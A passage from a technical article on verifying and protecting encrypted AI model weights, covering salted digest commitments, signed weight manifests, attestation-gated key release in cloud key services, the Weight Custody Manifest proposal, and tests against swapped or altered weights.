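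The owner can also keep the key on a server. *DupLESS* (Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, 2013) protects stored files this way, with users getting each file's encryption key from a key server instead of calculating it themselves. For weights, the owner's server could check whether a submitted digest belongs to the current model. Anyone testing guesses would have to query the server for each one, so the owner could limit and log the requests.

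Encrypting the manifest, which lists the expected digests, avoids publishing any value derived from the weights, and the operator sees only more ciphertext. The loader receives the key K1, decrypts the manifest and compares the H(W) inside with the one it calculates. Someone who stole K1 could write a manifest for another model, so the policy should still specify the digest of the encrypted manifest.

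Finally, the loader can send the digest directly to customers. In Cohere's service, the TEE generates its own encryption keys and includes the public key in the attestation, so the customer's software can verify that only the attested machine can decrypt its messages. A loader with this kind of channel can leave H(W) out of the report and send it to the customer with the first answer. The customer can't prove the value to anyone else unless the loader signs it. The owner must also authenticate customers before the loader sends them the digest, or the operator could open an account and request it.

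### Who needs the salt

The loader needs the salt to recalculate c from the decrypted weights, and the key broker can send it with K1. Wilcox-O'Hearn's rule about the added secret applies here too, since anyone who receives the salt can test guesses about the weights. If the salt leaks, every published copy of c becomes as revealing as H(W). If the owner loses it, nobody can check old records of c against the weights, so the owner should keep it for as long as an audit might need it.

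Customer A doesn't need the salt to detect a model change. If the company keeps the same salt for as long as it keeps the same weights, an unchanged c means an unchanged model. The company can choose how much the operator sees:

| What the owner discloses | Operator can test a candidate model | Operator can see that A and B share a model | Customer A can detect a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(W) in the attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
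| Salted commitment, one salt per release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salted commitment, separate salts for A and B | No | No | Yes |
| H(W), only inside the attested channel | No | No | Yes |

The third column assumes that customers A and B have separately encrypted files. With separate salts, A and B can't compare their values either. In every row, the operator may still learn that something changed by seeing a new file on its disk.

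A salt prevents public verification, because only people who have it can check whether a service runs a particular public model. The operator's attack and the public's check are the same calculation, so the owner can't block the attack and still let everyone run the check.

For a service that advertises an unmodified public model, the plain digest is clearly better, because the weights are already public and the digest is meant to let customers check them. Tinfoil says people routinely report wide variation in test results between providers that claim to serve the same model, and sometimes within one provider over time. A misconfiguration can also lower quality accidentally. A published digest lets customers rule out altered weights as the cause.

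Owners of private models have better reasons for secrecy, since they may not want competitors to know which base they used, how often they release, or whether a file for sale is genuine. Tinfoil puts the root hash of private models in the attestation so that customers can see that they get the same model every time. This seems to leak little about a heavily fine-tuned model, because no public file will match the hash and the operator usually notices a new release anyway. A salted commitment takes one extra hash and gives customers the same assurance that the model hasn't changed.

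A salted commitment hurts customers most when the company has something to hide from them, such as passing off the public base as a fine-tuned model, which a plain digest can reveal. Customer A can ask for H(W) inside the attested channel, but if A also operates the machines, as in NVIDIA's reference architecture, this would give the operator the digest. A can then ask for an independent auditor who receives the salt and checks the commitment against public models.

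## Signing a record that ties the two digests to one key

A company can name both H(C1) and H(W) in customer A's policy, but the hashes alone don't show that C1 decrypts to W. Anyone without K1 has to rely on a proof or on someone who has checked the link.

The loader can check the link between the two digests itself, because it hashes the encrypted file, decrypts it and hashes the result. A signed record of the link matters to people who act without decrypting, such as customer A when the attestation lists only H(C1) and the evaluation report lists H(W). If the company encrypted the public base model instead of the evaluated checkpoint, both documents would still look correct.

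The key commitment in C1 allows only one decryption, so the claim that C1 contains the weights behind H(W) is either true or false.

### One manifest per customer

A weight manifest is a short signed record of a model's digests, key identity and encryption settings. The company in the example signs one for each customer.

| Field | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Private checkpoint, version 7 | The same |
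| Plaintext entry | c | c |
| Ciphertext digest | H(C1) | H(C2) |
| Key commitment | S1, derived from K1 | S2, derived from K2 |
| Algorithm | AES-256-GCM, 16-byte tags | The same |
| Chunks | 32,768 chunks of 4 MiB | The same |
| Nonce rule | 7-byte prefix from the header, 4-byte chunk number, 1-byte last-chunk flag | The same |
| Associated data | "version 7" | The same |
| Hash method | SHA-256 over a list of SHA-256 chunk digests | The same |

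The plaintext entry c is a salted commitment to H(W). Both manifests use the same salt so that customers A and B can see that they share a model. For an unmodified public model, the company can use H(W) itself as the entry.

The version number lets a loader reject an older manifest whose signature is still valid. The key commitment repeats 32 bytes from the file's header, but it lets an auditor check a key before downloading the 128 GiB file. The auditor derives the commitment string from the key and compares it with the one in the manifest.

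The remaining fields describe how to get from the stored bytes to the weights and how to repeat the hashing. If the company switched to 8 MiB chunks, H(C1) and c would both change even though the weights hadn't. The hash function needs a field too, because the signing library that Red Hat describes supports both SHA-256 and BLAKE2, so two people can correctly calculate different digests of the same weights.

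An evaluator may have used an ordinary tool that hashes the file from start to end. The company can add a second plaintext digest to the record, calculated the same way and also salted, so that the evaluator's report also applies to the encrypted copies.

### Signing before or after encryption

The company could skip the manifest and sign either the plaintext weights or the encrypted file. In the 1990s, cryptographers designing secure email and payment messages argued over whether to sign before or after encrypting.

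Anderson and Needham (1995), in *Robustness Principles for Public Key Protocols*, advise signing first, because a signature on encrypted data doesn't show that the signer knows what the data contains. They also present an attack on the opposite order. Alice encrypts a message M with Bob's RSA public key and signs the ciphertext. Bob knows the factors of his own modulus, and at the key sizes they considered, he can use them to calculate discrete logarithms. He picks a different message M′ and finds an exponent x for which

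M′^x = M (mod Bob's modulus)

Bob then multiplies his public exponent by x and registers the result as his public key. M′ encrypts under this new key to the ciphertext Alice signed, so Bob can claim that she signed M′. Like the AES-GCM file that opens under two keys, her ciphertext corresponds to two messages because her signature didn't cover the key.

Signing before encrypting also has a problem, which Davis (2001) explains in *Defective Sign & Encrypt in S/MIME, PKCS#7, MOSS, PEM, PGP, and XML*. Bob can decrypt a message that Alice signed for him, encrypt it again for Charlie and send it on. Charlie sees Alice's valid signature and assumes that she wrote to him. The email standards in the paper's title all permitted this. Davis generally recommends making the inner layer depend on the outer one, for example by including the recipient's name in the signed message. Anyone who signs a ciphertext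 should also sign either the plaintext or the encryption key.

A signature on the plaintext weights W shows who released the model and stays valid when the encryption keys change. But the loader can check it only after decrypting, and it doesn't show which encrypted copy is current. A thief who has K1 and an old release can encrypt that release, and the company's old signature on it will still verify. If the signature is left unencrypted, the operator can also test candidate models against it, just as they could with H(W).

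The operator, the registry and the loader can all check a signature on C1 without the decryption key, but the signature doesn't identify the weights. If C1 turned out to contain the public base model, the company would not have signed anything false.

The manifest's signature covers the ciphertext digest, the plaintext entry and the key commitment, so it includes both additions Davis suggests. Anyone can verify the signature without K1, and the company can't later deny the specific claim it signed.

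### What the model-signing standards cover

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format from the Open Source Security Foundation for the signed lists of file hashes that publishers of open models already use. OMS keeps the list and its signature in a separate file, and it works with any model format and several kinds of signing key.

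The introduction doesn't mention encrypted files. The tool hashes files of any format, so it should accept C1 as well as W, but the list wouldn't show that the hash belongs to a ciphertext. An owner who signs the unencrypted folder should also encrypt the signature file, because it contains plaintext digests.

The Coalition for Secure AI's signing paper, which its board approved in September 2025, also recommends one signed manifest over all the files. Separate signatures could become inconsistent and would give consumers more steps to check. The paper advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also advises verifying just before loading. For encrypted weights, this suggests two signatures, one by the training team on the plaintext list when training ends and one by the packaging team on the weight manifest after encryption.

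The paper distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. Integrity claims give a model's digest, provenance claims describe the process and inputs that produced it, and property claims cover properties such as test scores. The claim that C1 is the encryption of W under the key with commitment S1 fits the provenance type, with W as the input and encryption as the process. OMS stores its list as an in-toto statement, a standard format for signed claims about software, and the Coalition says signers could add new types of content to it.

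A company could therefore put the weight manifest's fields in an OMS signature, but it would have to define them itself and write its own checking code. Maruseac and colleagues list support for custom fields as future work, and the Coalition treats confidential computing as an area for further research.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a record with a similar structure for quantized models. One signature covers the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the conversion tool, along with the rounding error in each layer. The proposal is an individual internet draft that expired on October 2, 2026, and it has no field for a ciphertext. A record for encryption could be simpler, because decryption returns the exact weights, so there is no rounding error to report.

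### Who can vouch for the link

A signature shows who claimed that C1 decrypts to W, but the claim is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge and honesty. Customer A can get the signed claim from several sources.

| Source of the evidence | What customer A has to trust | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| The company's signature | The company's honesty and its packaging process | Before delivery |
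| An encryption job in an attested TEE | The hardware and the job's code | Before delivery |
| Customer A's own loader | The hardware and the loader's code | After the first load |
| An auditor who has K1 | The auditor's honesty and competence | Whenever the auditor finishes |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and its software | After a very long calculation |

#### The company

The company's signature takes almost no compute to produce and is enough for a customer who trusts the company. The most likely error is that a packaging script pairs a new ciphertext with the digest of the previous build. The company can catch this by decrypting C1 and recalculating both digests before it signs. At the speeds assumed earlier, this takes 166 seconds on one core or 21 seconds on eight.

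The company's signature does not immediately prove to a suspicious customer that the manifest is true, but it leaves lasting evidence if the manifest is false. If the company later has to give K1 and the salt to an auditor, the auditor can show that the signed claim was false. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on the same incentive to be honest, since consumers choose whose claims to believe and trust an author less after a false one.

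*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, an April 2026 proposal, uses a record that the owner signs. In its scenario, a public agency scores grant applications with the help of a language model, which it keeps secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. At launch, the TEE measures the software, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the weights "or a verifiable pointer to sealed weights". An independent verifier compares the measurement with a reference manifest of approved hashes. The agency signs this manifest when it adopts the policy and places it in a public log, so it can't quietly change the approved model later.

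The proposal doesn't specify whether the approved model hash covers the encrypted or the decrypted weights. If it covers the encrypted weights, an auditor has to trust the agency about which model they contain. Publishing a digest of the decrypted weights in a public log could defeat the purpose of keeping the model secret, because the proposal allows the agency to use an open-weight model. An applicant could match the digest to a popular open model and practice on a copy, unless the agency published a salted commitment instead.

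According to the proposal, the agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the manifest that others use to check the agency, so an independent custodian would be preferable. A company that signs its own weight manifests has the same conflict.

#### An encryption job in a TEE

The company can run the encryption job as a measured program inside a TEE. The job reads each 4 MiB chunk of W into protected memory, hashes it, encrypts that same copy and hashes the ciphertext. It then signs the manifest with a key generated inside the TEE, and the attestation report includes a hash of the matching public key. A customer who accepts the job's measurement can conclude that the two digests came from the same pass over the data.

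For 50 customers, the job hashes the plaintext once and encrypts it 50 times, which takes about 82 minutes of processor time. It needs only one attestation for all 50 manifests because the same key signs them.

The job doesn't verify that W is a good model, or even the one the company advertises, so Customer A still has to match the plaintext entry to an evaluation report. If the company, which the customer suspects, owns the hardware, it could also try the physical attacks that extract attestation keys. Running the job on a cloud provider's machines makes these attacks harder.

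#### Customer A's loader

A loader that enforces both digests already calculates everything stated in the manifest. It can sign a statement that the file with digest H(C1) was decrypted with the key with commitment S1 and produced the weights with digest c. The company normally has no physical access to the operator's machines, so this statement can protect better against a dishonest company than one signed by a job on the company's own hardware. The loader can sign it only after the key broker has released K1 and the model has loaded once.

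The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* does half of this. Its startup hash covers the weights and the small add-on that its designers trained, and the TEE signs the hash together with a nonce from the verifier. For each answer, the TEE signs a hash that covers the system prompt, the committed inputs, the signed model measurement and the output, so a customer can trace the answer back to a set of weights. But the measurement has no field for an encrypted file or a key, so it doesn't link the weights to any ciphertext.

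On an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100, the startup hash took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. If the parameters are 16-bit, the weights take up 14 to 18 GB, so the system hashed only about 0.25 GB per second. The timing may also cover a second model that screens the answers, which would make the speed about 0.5 GB per second. At these speeds the example checkpoint would take four to nine minutes, compared with the 69 seconds estimated earlier for one core. An owner should therefore time the actual loader before relying on such estimates.

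In one of the paper's tests, a separate hardware attestation for each batch of requests added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. Attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with it reduced this to 0.003% to 0.005%.

The paper claims that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, but this isn't true of values that someone can guess. A loader that uses this design for private weights should sign the salted commitment instead of the plain hash.

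#### An auditor with the key

An auditor who receives K1 and the salt can decrypt C1 and check every digest in the manifest. The company must trust the auditor with the complete weights, unless the auditor's program runs in a TEE. Checking 50 customers' files takes about 2.3 hours on one core, plus the time to download 6.25 TiB. The auditor must repeat the work whenever the company changes a data key.

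The company could show the auditor less by encrypting each chunk under a separate key derived from K1 and committing to these keys in the manifest. After the company signs, the auditor would pick 300 chunks at random and receive only their keys, which would expose less than 1% of the weights. A completely different model would almost certainly fail on the first chunk. If only 1% of the chunks were wrong, the auditor would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

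#### A zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The company would prove that it knows a key and a salt such that the key matches S1, C1 decrypts under it to some weights, and those weights and the salt produce c. Customer A would learn nothing about the weights and wouldn't need to trust an auditor or any hardware.

The cost comes from the size of the file. A common approach turns the calculation into a circuit of simple logic gates and pays mainly for the AND gates. AES-256 needs about 7,200 of them for each 16-byte block, and SHA-256 needs about 22,600 for each 64-byte block:

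- Decryption: 2^33 blocks × 7,200 ≈ 6.2 × 10^13 gates
- Plaintext hash: 2^31 blocks × 22,600 ≈ 4.9 × 10^13 gates

The total is about 1.1 × 10^14 gates. In some interactive proofs, the prover sends only about one bit per AND gate, but that would still be 14 TB for this file. At an optimistic 10 million gates per second per core, the proof would take about 3,000 core-hours, more than 60,000 times the processor time of the auditor's check. An interactive proof also convinces only the party that took part, so the company would have to repeat it for each customer. Proofs that anyone can check later generally take the prover much longer.

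The grant-evaluation proposal also describes zero-knowledge proofs as impractical for large language models, but it is referring to proofs that a model ran correctly. Decryption is a simpler and more regular calculation, and the company could divide it among thousands of cores because each chunk is separate. A hash function designed for such proofs would remove most of the hashing work but not the AES work, which is more than half the total. For now, an attested encryption job can give customer A evidence of the same link within minutes, if A trusts the hardware.

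## Making key release depend on the digests

The signed manifest links H(C1), H(W) and K1, but the signature alone doesn't enforce it. The key broker can, because customer A's machines can't run the checkpoint until the broker releases K1. The company therefore needs to know what the broker can require of the weights before releasing K1.

### How the loader gets the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an exchange that works as follows for customer A:

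1. The company's key service holds the wrapping key. The operator's storage holds C1 and the wrapped copy of K1.
2. The loader connects to the key service over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. The operator's software carries the traffic but can't read it.
3. The loader generates a temporary key pair in the TEE's memory and asks the hardware for an attestation document that includes the public key. It sends this document and the wrapped K1 to the service.
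4. The service checks the document, unwraps K1, encrypts it to the public key in the document and sends back the result.

Only the TEE that generated the key pair has the private key, so only that TEE can decrypt the reply and obtain K1. Without this step, the operator could start the approved loader, take its genuine attestation document and use it to obtain K1 for an ordinary program.

An operator can still save the reply. Large quantum computers would break the public-key methods that most systems use today, such as RSA and elliptic curves, but would barely weaken AES-256. An operator who had saved both the reply and C1 could then recover K1 and decrypt the weights. Corvex (2026), an AI infrastructure company, protects this handoff with ML-KEM, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. Wrapping the stored copy of K1 with AES-256 makes it safer.

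None of the four steps refers to the weights.

### An approved loader can load any model

The loader that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe is generic, so its attestation is the same whichever model it is about to load. If a company uses this loader for both an expensive model and a cheaper one, a customer who has paid only for the cheaper model could start the approved loader, give it the expensive model's file and request that model's key. The attestation would still be valid, so the broker needs other information to decide which key the customer's site should get.

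Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar problem in c8s, the company's version of Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines). An attestation in c8s normally covers a whole machine, so pods (groups of containers) on the same machine share an attestation and could fetch each other's secrets. The broker also can't rely on the Kubernetes control plane to identify the pod requesting a secret, because the operator may run the control plane.

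c8s solves this by releasing a key only to an approved container image started with approved arguments. In Confidential AI's example, the arguments include `--model=/weights`, which tells the server which folder to read and doesn't identify the model in it. The server will load any volume mounted there that opens under the key.

### Ways to include the weights

The company can tie K1 to particular weights in several ways and can use more than one of them.

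#### A separate data key for each model

If each model has its own data key, the broker controls which models a site can decrypt. It releases K1 to customer A's site and refuses the keys to other models. It can recognize the site by a login credential or by a customer name in the measured configuration.

This solves the licensing problem, but it is still a key-only policy because the loader will accept any file encrypted under K1.

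#### A digest attached to the wrapped key

The company can wrap K1 with the ciphertext digest as associated data:

wrapped K1 = Encrypt(wrapping key, K1, associated data = H(C1))

The loader calculates the digest of the file it received and sends that digest with the wrapped key. The service can unwrap K1 only if the digest matches the one the company used. If a thief encrypts a backdoored model under K1, that file will have a different digest, so the loader won't get the key.

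The operator can still supply last month's file with last month's wrapped key, because the two match. To prevent this, the service has to check the digest against a list of current releases, or the company has to retire the old wrapping key. The company also has to limit who can wrap keys, because anyone with that permission can create a valid pair for another model.

This method also works with the plaintext digest, although the loader can't calculate H(W) until it has decrypted the weights. The operator's storage can hold a file containing the expected H(W), which the loader sends as the associated data. If the operator has edited the file, the service can't unwrap K1. If unwrapping succeeds, the value is the one the company attached, and the loader can check the decrypted weights against it.

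Not every wrapping method supports associated data. The AES Key Wrap standard doesn't, while AES-GCM does.

#### An expected digest in the launch configuration

The operator passes the loader a configuration file at launch, and the hardware includes the file's hash in the attestation. The loader, or the software that starts it, hashes the file it received and stops if the result differs from the attested hash. The broker releases K1 only if the attested hash is on its approved list.

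The file can specify H(C1), H(W) or both. The company has to approve a new configuration whenever a digest changes. The broker never receives the weights under this method. It confirms only that an approved loader is configured to reject weights that don't match the specified digests.

#### The ciphertext digest in a runtime register

Some TEEs have registers that software can add to after launch but can't reset without restarting the machine. Intel TDX has four of them, each 48 bytes long. If nothing else has written to the register, its value after the loader records a digest d is

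R1 = SHA-384(R0, d)

where R0 is 48 zero bytes and d is the SHA-384 hash of the list of ciphertext chunk digests.

The loader copies the 1 MiB list into the TEE's memory, hashes it and records the result. It must do this before requesting the attestation document, so that the document includes R1. The broker calculates the expected R1 from the manifest and compares it with the R1 in the document. After K1 arrives, the loader checks each encrypted chunk against the list before decrypting it.

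Hashing the list takes about half a millisecond, compared with 69 seconds for the whole file on one core. The register proves only that the loader has committed to a list, not that the operator has the complete file.

The record stays in the register, so a customer who requests an attestation later can see it too. If the loader records another model in the same TEE, the register's value changes and the broker will refuse to release the next key. An owner who wants several models on one machine can have the loader send a log of everything it recorded. The broker then recalculates the register's value from the log and checks each entry.

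AMD's SEV-SNP reports have no equivalent registers, so the loader can either use a virtual TPM, which emulates a security chip, or put the digest in a 64-byte report field that software fills in. That field must also cover the broker's nonce and the temporary public key, so the loader hashes all three together for every new report.

#### A manifest at the broker

The broker can keep its own copy of the signed manifest for customer A and send it back with K1, encrypted to the same temporary key. The loader then takes the expected digests from the broker, so the operator never handles them.

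The broker has to choose the manifest itself, because last year's still has a valid signature.

The company can approve a new release by replacing the manifest, without changing the loader or its launch configuration. But customer A then can't learn anything about the model from the launch attestation, so the loader has to add a digest to its later evidence.

| Method | Digests it can use | What the broker checks before releasing K1 | What changes with a new release |
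|---|---|---|---|
| Separate data key | None | Whether this site may have the key | The data key |
| Associated data | H(C1), or a claimed H(W) | Whether the digest belongs to the wrapped key | The wrapped key |
| Launch configuration | Either or both | The hash of the configuration | The configuration and the approved list |
| Runtime register | H(C1) | The register's value | The expected value |
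| Manifest at the broker | Either or both | The loader's measurement | The manifest |

### Why the plaintext digest has to wait

The broker can require H(C1) before it releases K1. The loader can't calculate H(W) until it has K1, so a release policy that includes H(W) can check only what the loader has committed to accept, not what it has decrypted.

This costs the owner little if the policy also names H(C1), because the key commitment in C1 allows only one decryption.

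Checking H(W) afterward is still useful because it catches a packaging mistake that paired the wrong ciphertext with the manifest. It is also the only check of the weights themselves if the policy doesn't include H(C1). If the check fails, the broker can't take K1 back, but it can withhold something else the service needs.

### Withholding a second secret

Customer A's software connects to the service only if the server can prove its identity with a certificate. The broker can release K1 when the loader starts and issue the certificate only after the loader has reported the right plaintext digest. In the example, this two-stage release works as follows:

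1. The loader records H(C1) in the runtime register, as described above, and requests K1. The broker checks the attestation and sends K1, along with the salt for the commitment c.
2. The loader decrypts the weights, hashes them, copies them to the GPU and calculates c. It records c in the same register, which now has the value R2 = SHA-384(R1, c′), where c′ is the SHA-384 hash of c.
3. The loader generates a key pair for the service and asks the broker for a new nonce. It requests a second attestation, which covers the nonce and the service's public key.
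4. The broker calculates R2 from its own manifest. If the attested value matches, it signs a certificate for the public key, valid for a day, for example.
5. The loader starts accepting connections. Customer A's software rejects any server without a current certificate.

If the wrong weights are loaded, they are in GPU memory but no customer sends them a prompt. The operator can't use an attestation from another machine that loaded the right model, because the certificate would be for that machine's key. Restarting the machine erases the private key, so the machine has to pass both checks again.

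Making key release depend on the digests moves the decision to accept a model from the loader to the broker. The broker compares the reported digest with its own copy, so it catches a loader that takes the expected digest from the operator or ignores a mismatch. It also catches a debug option that skips the hash, since the loader then has no digest to report. It doesn't catch a loader that calculates the hash incorrectly, or one that switches to another model after getting the certificate.

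The broker also has to be available twice during each start. If it goes down while the weights are loading, the GPU ends up holding a complete model but can't serve requests.

The certificate protects customer A only if A trusts the company, because the company could issue one to a server running a cheaper model. A customer who doesn't trust the company still has to check the attestation independently, as Li and colleagues recommend.

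Nobody seems to have deployed the two-stage release for weights yet. NVIDIA, Confidential AI and Corvex each describe a single release that depends on the software and hardware. In Corvex's system, the weights are unencrypted only in GPU memory, so code on the GPU would have to calculate H(W) for the second stage.

### What existing key services can check

The large cloud providers already release keys based on attestation. Their policies have fields for software, but a model owner usually has to arrange for a weight digest to appear in one of those fields.

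**AWS.** Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, produce an attestation document with numbered registers. Register 0 holds the hash of the enclave image. Amazon's key service, AWS KMS, can require particular register values, and can also require particular associated data, which Amazon calls the encryption context. A condition for K1 could read:

```
"StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "<hash of the loader image>",
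  "kms:EncryptionContext:weights": "<H(C1)>"
}
```

The loader supplies the encryption context, and the service can decrypt the wrapped key only if that context matches the one used to wrap it. The policy also requires a specific context value, so last month's file and wrapped key no longer work. The service returns K1 encrypted to the public key in the attestation document, as in the exchange above.

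The loader should also be able to record the digest in one of the registers Nitro leaves free for applications. It has to lock the register before requesting the attestation document, which lists only locked registers. Nitro Enclaves can't use GPUs, which makes them a poor fit for a 128 GiB model. For GPU machines, Amazon offers attestation of a whole virtual machine, with similar conditions.

**Azure** calls this feature secure key release. Its policy lists claims and the values they must equal, such as `x-ms-attestation-type` for the kind of TEE, `x-ms-compliance-status` for Microsoft's own check of the machine, and `x-ms-sevsnpvm-launchmeasurement` for the launch measurement. None of these claims is meant for checking model weights.

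The most useful claim is `x-ms-sevsnpvm-hostdata`, which contains the value the host supplied at launch. In Azure's confidential containers, this value is the hash of a policy that lists the permitted container layers, commands and environment variables. If the owner puts the expected digest in an environment variable or an argument, the claim covers it.

Google's Confidential Space runs a container in a TEE and gives it a signed token. The owner writes a condition on the token's fields, including `submods.container.image_digest`, `submods.container.args` and `submods.container.env`. The image digest identifies the software, and the owner can require an expected weight digest in the container's arguments or environment variables.

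Google's key service also accepts associated data, which can tie a wrapped key to H(C1). The access condition can't test that value, so an old file with its old wrapped key would still pass unless the owner disables the old key.

**Trustee** is the open-source key broker of the Confidential Containers project. The owner writes a policy in Rego, a general-purpose policy language, that can test any claim Trustee extracts from the evidence. A simple policy checks only an overall result, `input["submods"]["cpu0"]["ear.status"]`. A stricter one can check the launch configuration, or a runtime register if the loader has recorded a digest there.

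| Service | Software it can check | How the owner can include a weight digest |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | Image, kernel, application | Directly, as encryption context, or in a register |
| Azure secure key release | Launch measurement, container policy | In the container policy |
| Google Confidential Space | Container image | In an argument or environment variable |
| Trustee | Any measured component | In the launch configuration or a register |

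None of these services hashes the weights. Each receives a value from the loader or the launch configuration, so the result depends on an approved loader handling that value correctly. An Azure or Google policy that specifies only the image accepts any model the image can load.

### Who sets the conditions

The Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides this work among several parties. The model owner defines the approved measurements and the release conditions. A key-release authority stores the reference values, runs the checks and keeps the audit records. The platform operator runs the cluster and has no access to keys. NVIDIA expects the authority to use Trustee, so the model owner could add a weight digest to the release conditions without changing the architecture.

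Whether a key-release policy needs a separate digest for the encrypted weights depends partly on how the weights are delivered. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the owner to put the encrypted files inside the workload image, and a policy that specifies the image's digest then already covers them. If the files arrive separately, the image's digest doesn't cover them.

A digest in the policy is only as secure as the right to edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on a cloud service. With one policy edit, the attacker can grant themselves permission to decrypt and has no need to get past the loader at all. They consider three places for the key service:

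- The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient and often supports attestation already, but it is exposed to the stolen account and to the provider itself.
- A service on the owner's machine avoids both risks. The owner then has to protect the keys and validate attestation documents correctly, which is difficult.
- A service inside the TEE generates the key there and never lets it out. The RAND Corporation's report on securing model weights recommends this for the most dangerous models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

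Azure offers a partial remedy by letting an owner mark a release policy as immutable. Immutability suits a policy that contains a ciphertext digest, because the company should create a new data key for each release anyway and can give that key a new policy.

An operator can also get around the digest check by running an old loader. Suppose version 1 of the loader checks only authentication tags and version 2 adds the digest check. If the company leaves version 1 on the approved list, the operator can start it and receive K1 without a digest check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the general attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and advise owners to remove a retired TEE's access to the key service. The encryption context partly protects against this, since version 1 wouldn't send the right value.

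They also suggest keeping the key service offline for high-risk models and connecting it only when a loader needs a key. This works well when each start needs one key release, but it conflicts with any design that requires the TEE to contact the broker regularly.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

One such design is the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for these release conditions that the confidential computing company OPAQUE published as a developer preview. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026).

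The manifest identifies a model and lists the conditions for releasing its key, including approved measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence the broker must receive. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. As long as the broker checks both signatures, neither can loosen the conditions alone. In the example, the company would be the builder. It could also be the custodian, but then both signatures would come from the same company.

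The release closely resembles the exchange that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The broker issues a single-use challenge, and the TEE returns evidence tied to that challenge, including GPU evidence if the policy requires it. The evidence also covers a temporary public key, to which the broker encrypts the model key. Siddique calls this channel binding. The broker checks the evidence against a manifest that it has already pinned, or fixed as the approved one. Siddique explains that valid signatures alone don't give authority to a policy that the requester supplies.

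#### What the published tests cover

Siddique ran the project's public example with version 0.28.2 of its software kit. The broker released a key when the serving software had the approved measurement. When he changed the measurement, the broker refused and gave the reason `measurement not in accepted_measurements`. The example uses artificial evidence and a placeholder key, and it doesn't load any weights. It tests whether the broker detects a change in the software, but doesn't test whether it detects a change in the model.

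The project also publishes 91 test cases, which cover manifest signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and models derived from other models. The software passed all of them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the cases fall into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The tests use made-up certificate roots instead of the chip manufacturers' own, and skip the cryptographic checks of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the run a self-test, not an independent certification.

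A pass is therefore good evidence that the broker's logic follows the specification, but not evidence about any particular machine. OPAQUE told Help Net Security that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It said that two independent builds of the kit matched across 5,948 files, which would help an owner check that a published copy comes from the published source. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed either result.

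#### Renewing permission

Under WCM, the TEE must renew its permission at set intervals. If it misses a renewal, it must stop serving and erase the key. This lets the company withdraw a model after release, for example when a customer's contract ends or someone finds a flaw in the loader.

The TEE enforces this rule on itself, so it needs a clock that the operator can't slow down. It must also erase the decrypted weights from CPU and GPU memory, because deleting K1 alone would leave a working model in place. Siddique warns that a state change in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has wiped its memory.

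Renewal also makes running services depend on the broker. If the company sets a 24-hour renewal interval, a broker outage longer than a day shuts down every customer's service.

The renewal step could also check the plaintext digest. The loader would have finished hashing the weights by then, so the broker could refuse to renew if the reported digest didn't match the manifest. The wrong model would run for at most one interval. A short first interval, such as five minutes, would make this similar to the two-stage release but wouldn't require a separate certificate.

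#### Which digest identifies the model

Siddique says the manifest "identifies the model weights" but doesn't specify whether the identifier comes from the encrypted or the decrypted file. He adds that WCM can link to a signature in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which is used for signed lists of file hashes. Publishers normally sign unencrypted files, so a plaintext digest would fit that link more naturally.

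The choice of digest affects what the two signatures guarantee. If the identifier is a plaintext digest, the serving software has to check it. If the software skips the check, the manifest controls which program receives the key but not which model that program runs. If the identifier is a ciphertext digest, the loader can check it before requesting the key, but the company has to sign a new manifest every time it re-encrypts the weights.

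A company that adopts WCM should check how its version of the specification defines the identifier, since the format hasn't reached version 1.0 and may change. It should also confirm which component compares the identifier with the actual file, because the 91 tests can pass without any weights present.

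## Testing a policy against swapped, stale and altered weights

The public tests of the Weight Custody Manifest check the broker's decisions without loading any weights. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists nine tests for a confidential deployment, but none alters the weight file. In some of them, the tester starts an unapproved image, uses expired attestation data or leaves the GPU out of confidential mode, and checks that the machine doesn't get the key. The company in the example has to add its own tests, damaging or replacing customer A's file and recording what the loader does.

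### Ten faults and four policies

The table below assumes a bare setup, so that the results come from the policy and not from extra protections. Customer A's file has GCM tags and position-based nonces, but no version label and no key commitment. The company has also used K1 for version 6 and for another model. Each start has four steps:

1. The broker checks the attestation and releases K1. If the policy names H(C1), the loader first records the hash of its list of ciphertext chunk digests, and the broker checks that too.
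2. If the policy names H(C1), the loader compares each encrypted chunk with the list.
3. The loader checks the chunk's tag and decrypts it.
4. If the policy names H(W), the loader hashes the decrypted chunk and compares it with the plaintext list.

The number in each cell is the step that catches the fault. "Nothing" means that the wrong weights load and the service answers prompts.

| Fault | Key only | Ciphertext digest | Plaintext digest | Both |
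|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit | Tag failure (3) | Digest mismatch (2) | Tag failure (3) | Digest mismatch (2) |
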